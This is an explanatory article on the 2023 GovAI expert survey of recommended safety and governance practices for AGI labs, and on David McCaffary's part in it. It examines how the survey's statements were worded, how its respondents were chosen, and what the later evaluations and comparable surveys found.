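# David McCaffary and the design and respondents of the 2023 GovAI expert survey

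## The survey, its purpose and David McCaffary's part in it

In the spring of 2023, seven researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation that began at the University of Oxford, asked 92 experts how companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should behave. Fifty-one replied. They rated 50 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with the option to answer "I don't know". Each statement recommended something such a company should do, such as commission an outside audit of its models or appoint a chief risk officer. The median respondent took 11 minutes. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) reported that respondents on average agreed with all 50 statements. David McCaffary is the fourth of the paper's seven authors.

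Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor in the international politics of AI at Oxford, founded GovAI in 2018 as part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI became an independent non-profit in 2021. It groups most of its research under four headings: responsible development, regulation, international governance, and the governance of computing power. The expert survey belongs under responsible development, which covers how the makers of general-purpose AI should decide what to build and release. Respondents included staff of two organisations with ties to GovAI, which matters for interpreting the survey. Dafoe later moved to Google DeepMind, one of the companies that the statements address, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was GovAI's largest funder up to 2024, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023*.

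### AGI, AGI lab and practice

Respondents read three definitions before they saw any statement. Schuett and colleagues defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs as well as humans, or better, "across a wide range of cognitive tasks". They conceded that this is vague, and they took no position on whether or when anyone will build AGI. The definition does not specify how wide the range must be or which humans are the benchmark. For contrast, they cite OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system could plausibly meet the survey's definition without meeting OpenAI's if it beat people on a broad set of written tests but could not complete a job from start to finish.

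The vagueness of the AGI definition probably did limited harm, because the statements deal with matters such as the release of powerful models, information security and risk management, and hardly any depend on whether a particular system counts as AGI. The definition mainly serves to identify the companies.

The survey used "AGI lab" to mean an organisation with the stated goal of building AGI, and the authors named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They added Microsoft and Meta because these companies do similar research, such as training very large models. This is a sensible way to avoid leaving out big developers because of how they describe their ambitions, but a respondent who would hold Meta and Anthropic to different rules could give only one answer for both. The authors also thought that most of the practices would suit other companies building increasingly general systems,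 whether or not they aimed to build AGI, which suggests that the argument depends little on the word "AGI" in the label.

The third term, practice, covers the "internal policies, processes, and organizational structures at AGI labs intended to reduce risk". Examples include a chief risk officer and a rule that two people must approve any change to the training data. Because the definition depends on intention, a risk committee counts even if it never reduces any risk. Practices must also be internal to the lab, so a lab's own policy of telling a government before releasing a model counts, but a government licence for training large models would not.

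### From company practice to law

Schuett and colleagues explain the survey's purpose with a simple model of how governance mechanisms end up in law. Companies first experiment with different mechanisms, and best practices emerge from these experiments. These practices then inform the bodies that write technical standards, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Finally, legislators turn the standards into law. The survey's main purpose was to help best practices emerge by finding out which practices already had broad support and which needed more work.

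Tests for dangerous capabilities illustrate how a company's practice can become a standard and then law. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it experimented with such tests by commissioning the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, to look for risky behaviour in the model, including persuasion and long-horizon planning. If other labs arrange similar tests and converge on a method, that method becomes a best practice, which a standards body can write down and a legislature can require. These steps were already overlapping by the time the survey went out. ARC was drafting a standard for such tests while the labs were still working out how to run them, and the European Union was negotiating an AI Act that would probably contain rules for general-purpose systems. The authors say that the steps often happen in parallel, and that their findings might therefore also feed into standards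 and legislation.

They thought labs could use the list to look for gaps in their own conduct. The Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and civil society groups, was developing shared protocols for the safety of large models and could draw on the results. So could the European standards organisations preparing technical standards for the AI Act, and regulators in Washington and London. The authors hoped that labs would adopt best practices voluntarily, without waiting for these bodies to act.

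In the model, best practices come out of companies trying things, but a survey collects opinions, and some of the 50 practices had barely been tried. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all used red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, so an expert judging it had real cases to go on. But Schuett and colleagues could find no public sign that any lab had an internal audit team or a risk committee on its board, so experts who agreed that labs should have these were endorsing a proposal. Their agreement may still help with the second step, since a lab that knows what its peers and critics would welcome has a reason to go first, but only experimenting can show whether the practice works.

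The results did reach people concerned with the later steps. GovAI listed the survey first among its highlighted research for 2023 and reported that the results circulated widely among policymakers in the EU and the UK. It cited testimony or official documents that referred to two other papers from that year, but none that referred to the survey, so it is unclear how much influence the results had.

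### The timetable

The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023. The authors emailed an invitation and a reminder, then wrote again in the final three days, partly in case spam filters had caught the earlier messages.

On 5 May, while the survey was still open, the authors held a one-hour online workshop for the people they had invited to take it. Twenty-one attended. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The authors asked what stood in the way of best practices for AGI labs, what intellectual work might remove those obstacles, and how to do that work. One participant distinguished the difficulty of determining the best practices from the difficulty of spreading them. The first included the lack of agreed criteria for judging a model audit, and the second included the worry that a lab will give up profit for safety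 only if its rivals do too. Competition law might also hinder cooperation between labs, and if a lab identified and disclosed a risk, the disclosure might be used against it in court.

The authors also reminded those at the workshop to fill in the survey, so some respondents may have answered after discussing the subject for an hour with the people who wrote the questions. The workshop had 21 attendees and the survey received 51 responses, so they could make up a fair share of the sample or almost none of it.

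The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 11 May, three days after the survey closed. The authors had registered their analysis plan in advance, which probably helped them publish quickly. They also had reason to hurry. The day before the workshop, US Vice President Kamala Harris had invited the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies to the White House to discuss the risks of AI, and on 16 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before the US Senate. In *New Survey*, a summary for GovAI's website dated 5 June, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues mentioned both events and called the moment pivotal for AGI safety and governance.

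### McCaffary's documented work

McCaffary came to the survey from neuroscience and machine learning. In *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, a review written at Oxford's Wellcome Centre for Integrative Neuroimaging, McCaffary (2021) asked how a neural network can learn new tasks without forgetting earlier ones, and how far research on human memory can help. The usual failure is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites the connection strengths the network had learned for an old one. McCaffary concluded that no existing method adequately solved the problem, and that closer ties with neuroscience might suggest better ones.

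By early 2023 McCaffary was at GovAI and working on opinion surveys. *Preliminary Survey Results*, published on 17 April 2023, reported the first findings of a study of public attitudes to AI in eleven countries. McCaffary is second of its eight authors, who included researchers at Cornell, Syracuse, the University of Pennsylvania and the Council on Foreign Relations. He and two of his co-authors, Noemi Dreksler and Markus Anderljung, also worked on the expert survey, which opened nine days after the paper was published.

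The public survey was far larger. It covered 13,350 people, 4,000 in the United States and 9,350 in ten European countries. The polling company YouGov ran the American part online from 17 January to 8 February 2023 and matched its sample to census data on gender, age, race and education. Deltapoll ran the European part from 17 January to 28 February, starting with 10,500 respondents. The researchers dropped those who failed both attention checks. The United Kingdom supplied about a third of the remaining European respondents, so the researchers weighted the answers by national population as well as by age and gender.

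Respondents read a short definition of AI and then said how far they agreed that it "is a technology that requires careful management". The options were totally agree, tend to agree, tend to disagree, totally disagree and don't know. Across the whole sample, 91% agreed (92% in Europe and 91% in the United States).

The figure alone is limited evidence, because people would probably want any powerful technology managed carefully. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the question "invites consent from respondents", so they look at change over time. In the United States agreement had been 83% in 2018, and the share who totally agreed rose from 52% to 71% over the five years. If the wording encourages agreement, it should have done so about as much in 2018, so the rise is better evidence of a shift in opinion than the level is. In Europe agreement rose from 88% in 2017 to 92%,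 but this comparison is weaker because the 2017 question asked about AI and robots together.

The expert survey also asked people to agree or disagree with ready-made recommendations, so it has the same weakness as the public survey. It ran only once, so there is no earlier round to compare it with. Unlike the public survey, it offered a neutral middle answer, and the researchers chose respondents by judgment rather than seeking a representative sample.

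The division of work on the public survey is partly known. Dreksler led the running of it and had the final say on its content. Less is known about who did what on the expert survey. Jonas Schuett is the paper's contact author. According to a staff profile, GovAI's *Noemi Dreksler*, Dreksler led GovAI's survey work, including its work on expert views of AGI safety. All seven authors, including McCaffary, moderated the workshop and took notes. The author list is not alphabetical, so fourth place may reflect the size of McCaffary's contribution, but the paper has no statement of contributions to confirm this or describe McCaffary's work. The authors write as "we" throughout and describe the views in the paper as their own. No part of the design, the analysis or the opinions can fairly be credited to McCaffary alone.

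McCaffary does not appear on GovAI's May 2024 staff list or its 2026 staff page, *Team*. No GovAI biography or later published work of his has been found.

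## The fifty statements and how they were worded

Schuett and colleagues drew the 50 statements from four sources. Some describe what at least one AGI lab was already doing in early 2023, such as assessing a model's risks before deploying it or testing it for dangerous capabilities. Others describe plans, such as OpenAI's stated plan to commission outside audits of its models. Others come from proposals in the research literature, including audits of how a lab governs itself and the reporting of accidents to a shared database. The team also took ideas from discussions with experts and colleagues but gives no example of these.

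*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* does not give the source of each statement or a rule for what to include. The Unjournal, which commissions evaluations of research papers, published two evaluations of the survey in 2025. Both evaluators rated the paper highly, according to Reinstein and Pacchiardi (2025), in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, but one suspected a circularity, since people who work at labs will tend to agree with the statements if these were taken from what labs already do.

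The paper's examples are consistent with that suspicion. Its three examples of current or planned lab practices are also the three statements with the highest average scores, while incident reporting came tenth and governance audits 31st. But these are only five of the 50 statements, and labs may have started with the practices that almost everyone finds sensible.

### Eight areas that respondents never saw

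The authors sorted the statements into eight areas to make their discussion of the results easier to read, but did not use these areas in the survey itself.

| Area | Statements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 8 | Pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear; register large training runs with a state actor |
| Deployment | 8 | Release powerful models in stages; check customers' identities before giving them access |
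| Post-deployment | 4 | Monitor how people use deployed systems; have and practise an emergency plan |
| Risk management | 6 | Assess risks before training a powerful model; have a chief risk officer |
| External scrutiny | 7 | Pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities; let researchers from other labs examine a model before deployment |
| Information security | 6 | Guard against espionage; require two people for critical decisions |
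| Communication | 8 | Review research for potential harms before publishing it; avoid creating hype |
| Other | 1 | Run background checks on directors, senior executives and key employees |

The counts add up to 48 because the paper's discussion leaves out two statements, one on publishing the results of internal risk assessments and one on publishing the results of external scrutiny. Both would fit under communication.

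Some of the statements overlap, both within areas and across them. One recommends a risk assessment before deployment. Another says that labs should repeat it after a significant update, and a third says that they should also assess the risks of models used only inside the company. A fourth covers tests for dangerous capabilities, which the authors treat as part of risk assessment. Anyone who believes in assessing risks before deployment therefore has a reason to agree with all four, so each respondent's answers amount to fewer than 50 independent judgments.

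### Required and optional statements

Respondents had to answer 30 of the statements and could skip the other 20. The authors do not explain how they chose which to make optional. They say the survey's length limited how many practices they could cover, so the optional statements were probably a way to ask about more practices without respondents quitting partway through.

Twenty of the fifty statements were optional, but the paper's appendix marks only 19 of them with an asterisk. The missing asterisk belongs to the statement that labs should have a chief risk officer, and Schuett and colleagues also left it out of their summary on GovAI's website. All 51 respondents answered every required statement, while between 36 and 39 answered each optional one. Only 38 answered the chief risk officer statement. The totals confirm that it was optional. The 30 required statements received 1,530 answers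 and the 20 optional ones, including this one, received 755, which add up to the 2,285 ratings that Schuett and colleagues reported.

About a dozen people probably skipped all the optional statements, because the response counts for these statements are so similar. The scores for them therefore come mostly from respondents who were willing to spend longer on the survey. Four of the five statements with the lowest average scores were optional, so those four averages are based on fewer responses.

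### Wording that could change an answer

An application programming interface (API) lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers. Nearly all the statements say that labs should do something, but the one on APIs says that labs "should strongly consider only deploying powerful models" through an API. Someone who would prefer labs to publish their models could still agree that labs should consider using an API instead. The authors admit that they should have written this statement more clearly and that a plainer version might have received less support.

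Another problem is that some statements include their own standard of success. Respondents were asked whether they agreed that labs should take "adequate measures" against espionage and place "appropriate safety restrictions" on powerful models. Both statements are hard to disagree with, because people who disagree about what is adequate or appropriate can still agree that labs should do it. The survey did not ask what would meet those standards. By contrast, the statement that labs should not deploy models "much more capable than any existing models" rules out something a lab might badly want to do, and a larger share of respondents disagreed with it than with any other statement.

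The appendix lists one statement under the title "No open-sourcing". Open-sourcing a model here means publishing it so that anyone can download and run it. The statement is milder than its title, since it allows a lab to open-source a powerful model if it can demonstrate that doing so is sufficiently safe. The rest of the paper uses the title "no unsafe open-sourcing" to prevent misunderstanding. The new title doesn't specify that the lab has to prove safety. Under the full statement, a lab that cannot show its model is safe to publish must keep it closed, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

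The authors think the examples in two statements were too specific. The statement on enterprise risk management (managing risk across a whole organisation under one framework) named the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 31000. A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know", the highest share for any statement. The statement on security standards named ISO/IEC 27001 and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, and 14% gave the same answer. Naming frameworks may have contributed to these answers, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the statement on notifying people whom a model will harm named none and 22% of those who answered it also chose "I don't know". Enterprise risk management is also a business term that many AI researchers may not know, and the authors concede that they should have explained it more simply.

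Several statements combine recommendations that a respondent might want to separate. Under the one on safety incidents, for example, labs should report accidents and near misses to both governments and rival labs. A respondent who wanted governments, but not competitors, to receive these reports could not express that view. The distinction matters to experts. When the survey asked separately about notifying governments and notifying other labs before a release, notifying other labs scored lower.

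None of the statements has a date, and the authors recognise that some respondents may have thought of the next year or two and others of a time when AGI is close. The statements also don't mention the downsides of the practices. Reinstein and Pacchiardi quote an Unjournal evaluator who asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or outside audits "if they significantly delayed product releases". Safety staff and product managers at a lab could both support a practice in principle but disagree about whether to accept a three-month delay for it.

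### The tendency to agree

All 50 statements recommend more caution, so respondents expressed support for caution by agreeing. This makes the survey vulnerable to acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with a statement whatever it says. Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer (2005), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options*, report that more than a hundred studies have found the effect. They describe three explanations, each with some supporting evidence. Some people are agreeable by temperament and avoid friction. Others assume that the researcher believes the statement, and defer to the researcher as someone of higher status. Others answer quickly, and people who test a claim quickly tend to look for reasons why it is true.

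Deference seems unlikely among leading experts in the field. The shortcut is more plausible, because someone who answered all fifty statements in the median time of 11 minutes had about 13 seconds for each.

The standard test for acquiescence is to give opposite statements to two randomly chosen groups. Saris and colleagues cite a pair from an American study, in which one statement blamed individuals more than social conditions for crime and the other blamed social conditions more. Without acquiescence, the share who agree with the first statement should be no larger than the share who disagree with the second. The expert survey could have asked half its respondents whether they agreed that labs should notify a government before deploying a powerful model, and the other half whether they agreed that labs should be free to deploy without telling anyone. But with 51 respondents, each group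 would have had about 25 people, enough to detect only a large effect.

Researchers can also mix statements that point in opposite directions, so that the tendency to agree cancels out, but people make more mistakes with negative sentences. In one experiment that Saris and colleagues describe, people judged whether statements about numbers were true. They were wrong 35% of the time when the statement contained "not" and 2% of the time when it did not. Saris and colleagues prefer questions whose answer options fit the subject, which produced more reliable answers than agree/disagree questions in their surveys in the Netherlands. The survey's statement that "a significant fraction" of a lab's employees should work on safety could have become a question about what percentage should, with a choice of ranges. That would have reduced the tendency to agree and shown what respondents meant by "significant".

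It is unknown how much acquiescence raised the scores. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* reports inflation of up to 50% for the beliefs it covers, in surveys from the United States and China. That figure probably does not apply to experts answering questions about their own field. Saris and colleagues suggest that people may acquiesce most when they have no real opinion, and these respondents could also choose "I don't know". Their scores also varied a good deal between statements, which would not have happened if they had agreed with everything. A general tendency to agree would raise most scores together, so the ranking of the statements is better evidence than the overall level of agreement.

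The expert paper attributes the high agreement partly to the abstract wording of the statements. It does not warn about consent, a separate issue that Dreksler and colleagues raised about the public survey.

### "A feature, not a bug"

Schuett and colleagues deliberately worded the statements abstractly. They expected that respondents would have agreed less if the statements had specified exactly how to carry out each practice, but they see the high agreement as an advantage. In their view, the survey identifies ideas with broad support, and others can then work out the details.

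This is a reasonable way to begin, because there would have been little point in designing an audit scheme if most experts had rejected outside audits even in principle. Agreement in principle is less informative, because it does not guarantee support for any particular version. Suppose a third of experts want government auditors, a third want private firms and a third want non-profits, and each group would reject the other two options. All of them would agree that labs should commission third-party audits, but two-thirds would reject any given type of auditor.

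The authors' comments on deployment are also hard to reconcile with this defence. Respondents supported safety restrictions in general more than they supported releasing models in stages, offering them only through an API or keeping unsafe models closed. The authors suspect that these statements were "too general", because the right way to release a model depends on the circumstances. So they think abstract wording raised agreement across the survey but lowered it here. Both could be true, but then a low score could mean either that experts disliked a practice or that they wanted more detail, and the survey results don't show which.

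The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, illustrates how much more detail a rule needs than the survey's statements contain. The European Commission accepts the code as a way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The survey's statement on safety incidents is only that labs should report them. Under the code, a company must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, send updates every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The statement that labs should notify a state actor before deployment does not specify which one or what to tell it. The code requires a report to the EU's AI Office on the model's risks and the company's measures against them, as the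 law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. For third-party audits, the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that the code requires independent outside evaluators unless the company can show that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or that it could not find a qualified evaluator. An expert who strongly supported audits might well object to the second exemption. Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the survey, is listed as a working-group vice-chair on the title page of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), though this does not show that the survey influenced the text.

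### Practices that respondents added

At the end of the survey, respondents could name practices they thought were missing. The authors counted 50 further suggestions, which they reworded to protect anonymity. Two people proposed internal review boards, and two proposed "merge and assist" clauses, under which a lab promises to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI and help it instead. Each of the other suggestions came from one person, although several respondents raised the balance between profit and benefit to society.

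The suggestions include protecting whistleblowers, disclosing where training data comes from, publicly predicting how often AI will cause harmful incidents, considering caps on the size of models, and limiting the harm that could arise if AI systems turn out to be sentient. The count slightly overstates the number of new ideas, because two entries recommend realistic models of catastrophic risk in almost the same words, and one on registering large training runs largely repeats a statement from the survey.

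*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* concludes that the original 50 practices are not enough for good governance. The suggestions show gaps in the list, but nobody else rated them, so there is no way to tell how much support a cap on model size, for example, would have had. A later survey did measure support for whistleblower protection.

### A later survey on effectiveness

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked experts whether 27 measures would work. They invited 303 people and received 76 complete responses. Noemi Dreksler, who had worked on the 2023 survey, was a co-author, and many of the measures came partly from the 2023 survey's list of statements.

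Respondents rated how effectively each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and harmful bias. They could also answer that a measure was not yet technically feasible. They then chose the ten measures they thought would work best together, and could explain their answers in writing.

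Depending on the risk, between 62% and 87% agreed that outside audits before deployment would be effective, compared with the 98% who agreed in 2023 that labs should commission them. The range was 70% to 91% for reporting incidents and sharing security information, and 66% to 75% for whistleblower protection. The two surveys had different respondents and asked different questions, so wording alone may not explain the gap. But an expert can easily think that labs should do something while doubting that it would do much about a particular risk, such as biased models.

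Nobody disagreed in 2023 that labs should screen the customers of powerful models, but in the later survey 9% called such screening infeasible, more than for any other measure. Experts also used written comments to add conditions that they could not express in a rating. Several thought that the value of a risk assessment depended heavily on who carried it out, since a company assessing its own model has an interest in releasing it.

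Uuk and colleagues still used an agree/disagree scale, so acquiescence may have raised their figures too. Respondents also had to choose ten of the 27 measures, which avoids that problem. Almost two-thirds chose outside audits, which is stronger evidence of support than a high rating on a list where every item can score well. But Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. They also left costs largely aside and caution that experts who thought a measure would be effective did not necessarily want it adopted.

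## Who was invited and who answered

Schuett and colleagues drew up their list of 92 experts in four steps. They first chose the sectors to cover: AGI labs, academia, civil society (non-profits and think tanks), and a catch-all category for government, consulting firms and other technology companies. They then chose organisations within each sector, and people within each organisation. Finally, they added experts from outside those organisations.

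The researchers judged expertise by the number, quality and relevance of a person's publications and by the person's role in a relevant organisation. Using both criteria made sense because either alone could miss experts, such as a lab's head of security who may have published nothing or an independent researcher who may hold no post. But the paper gives no minimum for either criterion and does not list the organisations, so another team could follow the same four steps and invite a rather different group of 92 people.

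The authors call their sample purposive, meaning that they chose people for their knowledge rather than at random. This suits a subject that few people have studied, since a random sample of lab employees would probably include many who had never thought about how to audit a model.

In a random sample, everyone in a defined population has a known chance of selection, so a statistician can calculate how far the sample's answers are likely to be from the population's. The 92 people invited to this survey were not selected that way, so its results cannot be generalised by calculation. If 98% of respondents agreed with a statement, it does not follow that 98% of experts agree, give or take a few points. The paper's charts show 95% confidence intervals, but these describe a wider group of experts only if the 51 respondents were like a random draw from it.

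### Invitations, reminders and anonymity

The authors sent the invitation and reminder through Qualtrics, an online survey service. They also sent late follow-up emails, partly to make the respondents more representative of everyone on the list.

The response rate was 55%, which the authors describe as high compared with earlier surveys of AI researchers. It is, but the comparison is slightly uneven because the authors also considered people's availability and willingness to take part when choosing whom to invite, which favoured those who seemed likely to reply.

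The researchers used one Qualtrics survey to ask for consent and another to ask for views, and respondents gave their name and affiliation outside the form that held their views. Lab employees could therefore disagree with something their employer did without putting their name to it. The researchers published the ratings but withheld the written answers and the data on sector and gender. This was a reasonable precaution with 51 respondents. Only one person reported working for a consulting firm, and if the sector data had been public, anyone who knew who that was could have looked up all their answers. Without that data, outsiders cannot check the paper's comparisons between sectors.

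### Sector and gender

Of the 51 respondents, 32 were men, 14 were women and five preferred not to give their gender. Respondents could choose more than one sector, and they made 57 selections in total.

| Sector | Ticks | Share of 57 ticks | Share of 51 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI lab | 25 | 43.9% | 49.0% |
| Academia | 13 | 22.8% | 25.5% |
| Non-profit organisation | 7 | 12.3% | 13.7% |
| Think tank | 6 | 10.5% | 11.8% |
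| Other technology company | 1 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Consulting firm | 1 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Government | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Other | 1 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Preferred not to say | 3 | 5.3% | 5.9% |

The paper gives only the share of ticks, though it labels this "percentage of total sample". Its 43.9% for AGI labs therefore understates the share of respondents who said they worked at one, which was 25 of 51, or 49%. About half of the answers came from employees of the companies that the statements address.

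No respondent selected government as their sector, although the researchers had included it among the sectors to cover and hoped regulators would use the findings. As a result, no one who said they worked for a state rated the several statements that labs should report to a "state actor".

The paper is also inconsistent about the size of its groups. The discussion gives 25 people from labs, 13 from academia and 13 from civil society, while the appendix tables give 25, 11 and 11, with no explanation for the difference. The smaller numbers would make sense if the analysis counted each person in only one group, because they add up to 47, which leaves the three people who gave no sector and one from elsewhere. Either way, the academic and civil society groups are small, and they shrink further on the optional statements. Only 11 people from the two groups combined rated the statement that labs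 should notify other labs before deployment.

### The 33 named respondents

After completing the survey, thirty-three respondents agreed to have their names published. Among them are Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford; and Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND. They answered as individuals, not for their employers. They did not see the paper before it came out, so being listed does not mean they endorse its conclusions.

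Eleven of the 33 list Google DeepMind as their affiliation and one lists Anthropic. None lists OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta. Ten list universities, all in Britain, the United States or Canada. Four list think tanks, two list the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, one lists GovAI itself, and one lists Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. Three give no affiliation.

Twenty-five respondents said they worked at a lab, but only 12 of the named respondents list one, so about 13 lab employees are not identified as such in the list. Most of them are probably among the 18 people who did not agree to be named. Their employers have not been published. Some may have worked at OpenAI, but the paper does not confirm that anyone there replied. Google DeepMind employed at least 11 of the 51 respondents, and possibly as many as 24 of the 25 from labs. An average for "AGI labs" may therefore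 largely reflect the views of one company's employees.

Several named respondents had ties to GovAI or to the survey's authors. Robert Trager was at GovAI when he answered. Allan Dafoe, one of the 11 from Google DeepMind, had founded GovAI. Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder. The paper's reference list shows that at least six of the 33 had written papers with one or more of the survey's authors: Dafoe, Shahar Avin, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Gillian Hadfield, Andrew Trask and Hannah Rose Kirk. The survey cites one of those papers, by Kirk, Jonas Schuett and two others, for its statement on governance audits.

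Ties like these are hard to avoid in a small field where people often write together. There is no evidence that they changed anyone's answers, and because the answers were anonymous, nobody could win favour with GovAI by agreeing. The ties do matter to who was invited, since the authors concede that they probably favoured experts they knew. They do not discuss particular connections, and their acknowledgements name no funder.

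### The 41 who did not answer

Fifty of the 51 respondents agreed that labs should assess a powerful model's risks before deploying it. If none of the 41 people who were invited but did not respond would have agreed, the share among all 92 invited would be 50 out of 92, or 54%. If all 41 would have agreed, it would be 91 out of 92, or 99%. Without assumptions about the 41, the share could be anywhere between these figures.

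The lower figure is still a majority. At least 47 people agreed with each of 16 of the 50 statements, which is more than half of the 92 invited, whatever the others thought. These include the statements on outside audits, red teaming, reporting safety incidents and pausing the development of dangerous models. No optional statement could reach 47, because at most 39 people answered any of them. Sixteen people agreed that labs should notify other labs before deployment, so the share of all 92 who agree could be anywhere from 17% to 76%.

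Neither extreme is likely, since people ignore surveys for many reasons unrelated to their opinions. But people with a particular view may have been more willing to answer. Someone who thinks talk of AGI is a distraction has less reason to spend 11 minutes answering questions about what "AGI labs" should do, and would probably have given lower scores.

Researchers can reduce this risk or try to measure it. AI Impacts, which has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers, did both in 2023. According to its *FAQ*, the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would not be especially drawn to it. The group paid respondents and sent many reminders. It also looked up details of people who had not replied, and found that women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate. To check whether people with a strong interest in the risks were driving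 its results, it looked separately at those who had given the subject little thought. Their median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster was the same as that of all respondents.

Schuett and colleagues report no comparison between the people who answered and those who did not. They also do not say how many of the 92 people invited worked in each sector, although they could have published this without identifying anyone. If 45 of the 92 worked at labs, lab employees replied at about the same rate as everyone else. If only 30 did, 83% of them replied, compared with 42% of the others, and the even split between lab employees and everyone else in the survey would be due in large part to who chose to answer.

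### The authors' reservations and their reply

The authors acknowledge that choosing "leading experts" involved subjective decisions, that they probably missed some people who belonged on the list, and that those who answered may differ from those who did not.

They also acknowledge that they mainly sought people with a record in AGI safety and governance. They suggest that later surveys include younger and less well-known people, experts in safety engineering, organisation studies, human-computer interaction, and science and technology studies, and people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The omission of those industries matters most for statements about practices with a long history outside AI, such as internal audit, enterprise risk management and the reporting of near misses. Someone who had run an airline's incident-reporting system, for example, could have judged the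 statement on near misses from experience.

The authors argue that a sample of 51 is less of a problem than it seems, because the 92 people invited include many of the leading experts in a relatively small field. This is a fair point. If the field had only 150 leading experts, for instance, the respondents would make up about a third of them. But nobody has an agreed list of leading experts, and the authors decided who counted as one. Their argument is persuasive for readers who would have chosen much the same people, but it does little to answer critics who think the field itself is too narrow.

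### The Unjournal evaluation

That criticism came up when two anonymous evaluators reviewed the paper for The Unjournal. Lorenzo Pacchiardi and David Reinstein managed the process and published the results on 27 May 2025. In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (2025), they declare a minor conflict of interest concerning the second evaluation, which went through The Unjournal's stream for applied and policy work.

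The Unjournal's evaluators give papers percentile scores, where 70 means that a paper is better than 70% of the serious research the evaluator has come across in the same area in the past three years (Reinstein 2025, *Unjournal data update*). In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) ranked 45 papers by their average overall score from these evaluators, and the GovAI survey came 31st. That can still be a high score, because the average across the 45 papers was 74. The ranking is rough, since two evaluators of the same paper sometimes differed by 30 points or more.

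The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) lists a possible "over-representation of safety-minded respondents" among the paper's main limitations. In the passages that Reinstein and Pacchiardi quote, the first evaluator worries that the sample leans towards people already inclined to favour strict safety rules, and notes that over 40% of respondents worked at AGI labs.

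Working at a lab does not by itself make someone safety-minded, but the objection is stronger given how the authors chose people within the labs. They looked for knowledge of AGI safety and governance, so they would have tended to find staff who work on those subjects. Two of the named respondents from Google DeepMind, Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah, had just published an account of the strategy of the company's alignment team, which works on making AI systems do what people intend. The 25 lab respondents may represent such specialists well, but they are a poor guide to the views of a lab's engineers or of its executives, who decide whether to adopt the practices.

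One evaluator also questioned the paper's claim that its findings suggest labs need to improve their risk management. The evaluator could agree that labs need to improve but found it hard to see how this followed from the results. The objection is sound, because the survey collected opinions on what labs should do, not data on what they were doing. The authors' evidence of a gap between the two comes from their search of public information.

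Klotzbücher and colleagues report that 16 of the 57 evaluations they tracked received a formal written response from the paper's authors. Schuett and colleagues do not appear to have published one. In August 2025, Reinstein called for a similar survey that would take respondent selection and question design more seriously.

### A survey of more than 4,000 researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, which recruited respondents by a rule that others could repeat. The team at University College London started from 43,325 papers posted on arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 in artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. They randomly selected 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors and emailed each an invitation and two reminders in June and July 2024. The final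 dataset contains 4,260 responses.

Under this rule, invitations did not depend on whom the researchers knew, but people who work on AI policy or security and never post papers on arXiv could not be invited. The team drew the names at random, but few people replied. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who opened the survey and started it. The 4,260 usable responses are 4.3% of the people invited. AI Impacts, whose own survey O'Donovan and colleagues criticise, objects to the low response rate and says that the paper appears to report no attempt to reduce or measure the bias this might cause.

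The bounds for the 92 GovAI invitees are narrow compared with those for the larger survey. In that survey, 87% of researchers thought that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, but by the same calculation, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 4% to over 99%. A large sample reduces chance error but doesn't correct for people who decline to answer. Most of the people invited to GovAI's survey answered, but its weakness is that its authors picked them by hand.

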